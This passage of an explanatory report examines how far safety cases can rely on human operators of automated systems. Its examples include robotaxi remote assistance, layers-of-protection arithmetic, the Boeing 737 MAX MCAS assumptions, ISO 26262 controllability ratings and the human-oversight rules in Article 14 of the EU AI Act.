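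The plan depends more on the reactors than on the crew. NuScale designed them to shut down and cool themselves without pumps or operator action, so a reactor with a fault can wait while the crew deals with another. In the formula's terms, its neglect time is long even after a fault, unlike that of a ferry with a boat 20 seconds away. NuScale also tested crews in a simulator with trouble in several reactors at once, but no plant of this kind has operated yet.

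An earthquake or a loss of grid power could affect every reactor at once, much as the power cut affected Waymo's cars. Park and colleagues (2019), whose work Gargadennec summarises, found that SPAR-H needed additions to cover accidents at several units, including a way to judge how much one operator action depends on another.

### Laying out the control room

A control room needs enough screens to show a live view of every vehicle if the operator has to spot hazards the machine misses. If the operator only waits for calls, full camera views of one vehicle at a time are enough. In the ferry experiment, operators had a map of the canal and a close-up plan of each ferry, but only one main view for steering, which they had to switch between ferries. When they supervised three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over without warning, none of them did so in time.

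For an operator who supervises several vehicles, a sensible layout has one set of controls and an overview that always shows each vehicle in the same place. The overview should show who is in control of each vehicle, whether its link is working and how long it has been waiting. The name of the vehicle being controlled should appear beside the joystick, because people easily confuse identical equipment. Nuclear operators, for example, have worked on the wrong reactor.

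Staff should take the most urgent calls first, rather than answering in order of arrival. A car in the way of an ambulance should be dealt with before one with an untidy cabin, and Waymo told San Francisco officials that it had set up a triage system after the power cut. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that when cars block one another, staff may have to free particular ones first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. When calls are equally urgent, staff should take the shortest first. If a 5-minute call and a half-minute call arrive together, taking the short one first cuts the average wait from 2.5 minutes to 15 seconds. Emergency services need their own line, with staff who do nothing else during a surge.

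An agent from a pool starts each call with no knowledge of the vehicle, so the request should include the location, the last several seconds of video, the software's interpretation of the scene, and any earlier agent's answer. A short clip is safer than a still picture for a question like the one in Austin, since a flashing light can be dark in a single frame, though investigators have not said whether this happened there. Because a wrong "No" to that question could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" would only delay the car a minute, the software could require a second agent to agree before the car moves, preferably one looking through a different camera.

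When operators watch the same vehicles for a whole shift, the incoming operator should go through each vehicle's faults, silenced alarms and recent takeovers with the outgoing one at handover, and then repeat them back.

The limit on vehicles per operator depends on how long a vehicle can safely wait. If a stopped car can wait 5 minutes, the table suggests a limit of about 20 per lone operator, and a pool of operators can manage more. If a vehicle needs a person within 20 seconds, the operator has to be free almost all the time. In the table, even an operator with ten vehicles would be busy when one call in four came in. A ferry company could avoid this problem by staggering departures so that each operator has only one ferry crossing at a time.

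The limit also has to fall when calls surge. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer vehicles available if they are overloaded. An automatic trigger, such as a waiting time of two minutes, would be safer than leaving the decision to a supervisor, who is likely to be busiest then.

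## How much may a safety case count on the operator?

Before running a chemical plant or a fleet of driverless vehicles, a company often has to show that it can do so safely. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In Britain, companies that run the most hazardous chemical sites make this argument in a safety report to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, they must show that they have taken all the measures necessary to make the risks as low as reasonably practicable.

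A safety case normally relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident. An operator who responds to an alarm is often one of these layers, and the company has to decide what failure rate to assume for this person.

### One accident in 10,000 years

Layers of protection analysis, a common method in the process industry, multiplies the frequency of a fault by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. Suppose a cooling valve jams once every ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator has time to open a bypass. If the operator doesn't, an automatic trip shuts the plant down. The trip fails once in 100 demands and the operator once in 10, so:

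accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one accident in 10,000 years. The result changes with the operator's chance of failure.

| Operator | Chance of failure | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Has a clear display | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Has a misleading display | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Never responds | 1 | 1 in 1,000 years |

The operator cuts the accident rate tenfold with the clear display but only halves it with the misleading one. SPAR-H assigns a diagnosis a 0.5 probability of error when a misleading display is the only thing wrong. Wallace, in *Human Factors Design Considerations for Complex Systems*, reprints the worksheet and urges engineers to use such methods early in a design, while they can still change the display.

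The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip share a sensor, and that sensor causes 30 percent of the trip's failures. In those cases the operator never hears an alarm. The accident rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.00037, or one in about 2,700 years, although the operator is as reliable as before.

### What an operator needs for a tenfold credit

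A safety case can usually count on the operator to cut risk by no more than a factor of ten. HSE's *Control systems* gives one in ten as the typical probability that an operator fails in a well-designed system, and allows a lower figure only for sites that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm claimed to cut risk by more than a factor of ten counts as a safety instrumented system, so it must meet BS EN 61511, the standard that also covers automatic trips.

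The limit applies to the whole chain, from the sensor and the alarm to the person and the valve. If the equipment in the chain fails one time in 50 and the person one time in 10, the chain fails about 12 percent of the time, which is too often for the full credit. To get the full credit with the same equipment, the person could fail at most about 8 percent of the time.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), written by consultants who advise companies on this method, sets out when a company may assume without further calculation that the operator will fail one time in ten. The operator must have at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, work out the cause and act. Written instructions must define when and how to respond, one person must be able to do it all, and the plant must show whether the action worked. If any of these conditions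 is not met, the company has to support the figure with a calculation or its own data. The paper also calls for at least 5 minutes for a response from the control room and 10 for one out in the plant.

A safety case gives an operator no credit for correcting a problem caused by their own mistake, because whatever led to the mistake, such as fatigue, may still be affecting them.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, reach a similar figure from accidents and interviews with experts. They estimate that people need up to about ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Many supervisors of automation have far less time, from about a minute on a ship with dynamic positioning to about ten seconds in a Level 3 car. None of these supervisors would earn the standard credit under the process industry's conditions.

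Drills can test the claimed failure rate. If operators succeed in 29 drills out of 29, the company can be 95 percent confident that they fail no more than one time in ten. Supporting a rate of one in 100 with the same confidence would take 299 drills without a failure. Bridges and colleagues suggest a drill a year for each operator, so a unit with ten operators would need three years to support even the one-in-ten claim. Operators in a drill are also expecting trouble, so drills show whether they know the response, but not whether they would notice the alarm on an ordinary night.

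Many sites might not be able to justify a credit based on operators failing one time in ten. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, guidance for the oil and gas industry, recommends an average of one alarm every ten minutes and a peak of ten. The actual averages it lists are between five and nine alarms every ten minutes, and the peaks between 180 and 350. THERP puts the operator's chance of failure at one in four for each alarm in such a flood, so the credit would not hold there. Darwin Logerot, of the automation company Emerson, asked in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (2022) whether companies do enough to ensure the 90 percent success rate they claim. British regulators wrote in an abstract for EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, that sites vary in how they demonstrate that operators can detect, interpret and act on alarms.

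### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX also depended on what it assumed about the pilots. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high, so Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted during manual flight with the flaps up, whenever one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, gave a high enough reading. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it started again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

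Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would easily recognise the movement, act immediately to counter it and follow a procedure they knew from memory. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume immediate action, but didn't define it in seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a reaction time of about four seconds, and that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

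Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time.

Based on the assumed response, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The FAA's usual targets allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If a malfunction happens as often as a major failure is allowed to, and the aircraft survives only if the pilots respond, they can fail to respond no more than about one time in 10,000 to meet the catastrophic target. The process industry would want special justification for assuming a failure rate below one in ten. The FAA also prohibits designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one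 sensor.

Three crews then faced the real failure. In each case the left sensor read too high, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed.

| Flight | Left sensor above right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the trim motor and trimmed by hand | Landed |
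| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the motor with the nose still trimmed down, and later apparently switched it on again | Crashed, 157 dead |

After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the fault and told pilots to leave the trim motor off. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches to turn the motor off, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the aircraft crashed, they made two short trim movements that were possible only if the motor was on again. MCAS pushed the nose down five seconds later.

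If pilots facing this fault failed one time in ten, two or more failures in three flights would happen about 3 percent of the time. Three flights are too few to estimate the true rate, but that many failures are hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 10,000.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. In seven recommendations, it urged the FAA to require Boeing and the makers of other US airliners to recheck every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The rechecks should take into account all the alerts the failure could trigger, and the manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop proven methods for testing such assumptions and write them into its rules. It asked the FAA to set standards for displays that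 show pilots which action to take first, then require such displays, and to alert regulators abroad.

A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the chance of human error with a particular aircraft system, although nuclear engineers had by then been using THERP for almost two decades. A better estimate would have helped only if the analyst had listed the alerts that Boeing's assessment left out. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors, so the aircraft now depends less on the pilots' response.

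### How other rules rate the person

Carmakers give drivers credit through ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate a possible fault by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how controllable it is. Controllability is the share of drivers, or other people on the road, who could avoid the harm. Together the ratings set a safety level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday situation, the levels are:

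| Controllability | People who could avoid the harm | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | D |

The standard's target for random hardware failures is ten times looser at levels B and C than at D, so credit for the driver can again loosen that target by at most a factor of ten.

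A carmaker can support a C2 rating by testing 20 drivers. If all of them cope, it can be 95 percent confident that at least about 85 percent of drivers would, slightly less than the 90 percent in the C2 definition. ISO 26262 also assumes that drivers are fit to drive and obey the law, so a C2 rating is not much evidence of how someone like the drunk driver in Philadelphia would cope. The standard covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation, as when BlueCruise's cruise control did not slow for a stationary car.

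Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's review programme for reactors, designers have to test whole crews in a full-scale simulator, and the plant keeps monitoring crew performance after it opens. The programme doesn't give the operator a standard credit. Boeing's simulator work lacked a test that started with the faulty sensor and included all the resulting alarms.

Passing this test still depends on what the designers measure. Mortenson and Boring (2018), in *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, point out that the common measures, which are time, workload and situation awareness, leave out many of the factors that human reliability analysis expects to affect performance. They want designers to run small usability tests from the first day of a project and use the errors people make to improve the estimates.

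Human readiness levels, a US standard since 2021, measure how ready a design is for the people who will use it. They are modeled on NASA's nine technology readiness levels for equipment. At levels 1 to 3, the designers work out what people will need. At levels 4 to 6, they test prototypes with users in increasingly realistic conditions. At levels 7 to 9, they test the finished system in operation and then monitor how people perform with it.

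Comparing the technology and human readiness scales can show when development of the machine is ahead of work on its operator. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, assessed an autonomous ferry project after the fact. The technology was at readiness level 4 to 5, but the project had only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2, despite the team's extensive work with users. Much of the gap was in documentation and could be filled from existing material, which is a reason not to treat a low human readiness level as proof of a bad design.

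### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias named in the Act. If a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

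Awareness is probably the weakest of these measures. Urging Mackworth's observers to concentrate did not help them detect more signals, and the programmers who missed silent defects knew that the tests were incomplete. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer can create such a context by giving one person too many cases to check, however the provider has designed the screen.

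Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move if the standards are late again.

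Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Even without this exemption, Article 14 would not cover many of the machines in the accidents described earlier, because cars, aircraft and marine equipment come under their own EU laws. Regulators must write those laws with the Act's requirements in mind. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add equivalent rules for it by August 2028.

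### Safeguard or scapegoat?

Some critics think that human oversight that exists only on paper mainly gives a company someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Tempe crash is strong evidence for this view. The NTSB blamed both Uber and the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she was watching a television show, but she did not control the decisions to remove the second person and to delay the braking.

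Oversight can also be impossible to do well, even for willing experts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's marking of student tests, and told them that university rules required a human check. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshop exercise was meant to gather ideas for better screens, so it did not measure how many errors people normally miss.

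Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, defend human control partly because it makes responsibility clearer. If the people in charge can show they took reasonable care at the critical stages, this provides a basis for deciding who is responsible. But Liu and Xu also require that these people understand the system and can intervene effectively. The first Lion Air crews could hardly do so with software Boeing had not told them about. Having a person in charge does not always protect the company either, since the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and held that the pilots were not to blame.

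The case for keeping an imperfect operator is that people sometimes catch failures that nobody planned for. On the Lion Air flight before the accident, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who had just come on shift suggested closing a valve, which stopped the leak. Bridges and colleagues add that operators can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Such successes are probably under-recorded, because a fault that someone corrects in time seldom leads to an investigation.

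Successes like the Lion Air captain's don't justify a number for operator recovery in a safety case, because nobody can rehearse a response to an unforeseen failure or measure how often people would succeed. His success also protected only his own flight. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer, but the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

The evidence for both positions fits the same policy. A company should count on the operator only for a response that meets conditions like those of Bridges and colleagues. It should still give the operator the means to intervene in other situations, but take no credit for those interventions in the safety case. If the operator in the valve example had only a minute to act, the company should assume that they always fail, which leaves one accident in 1,000 years. Adding a second, independent trip that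 fails one time in ten would bring the rate back to one in 10,000 years, and any successful intervention by the operator would reduce the risk below the figure in the safety case.
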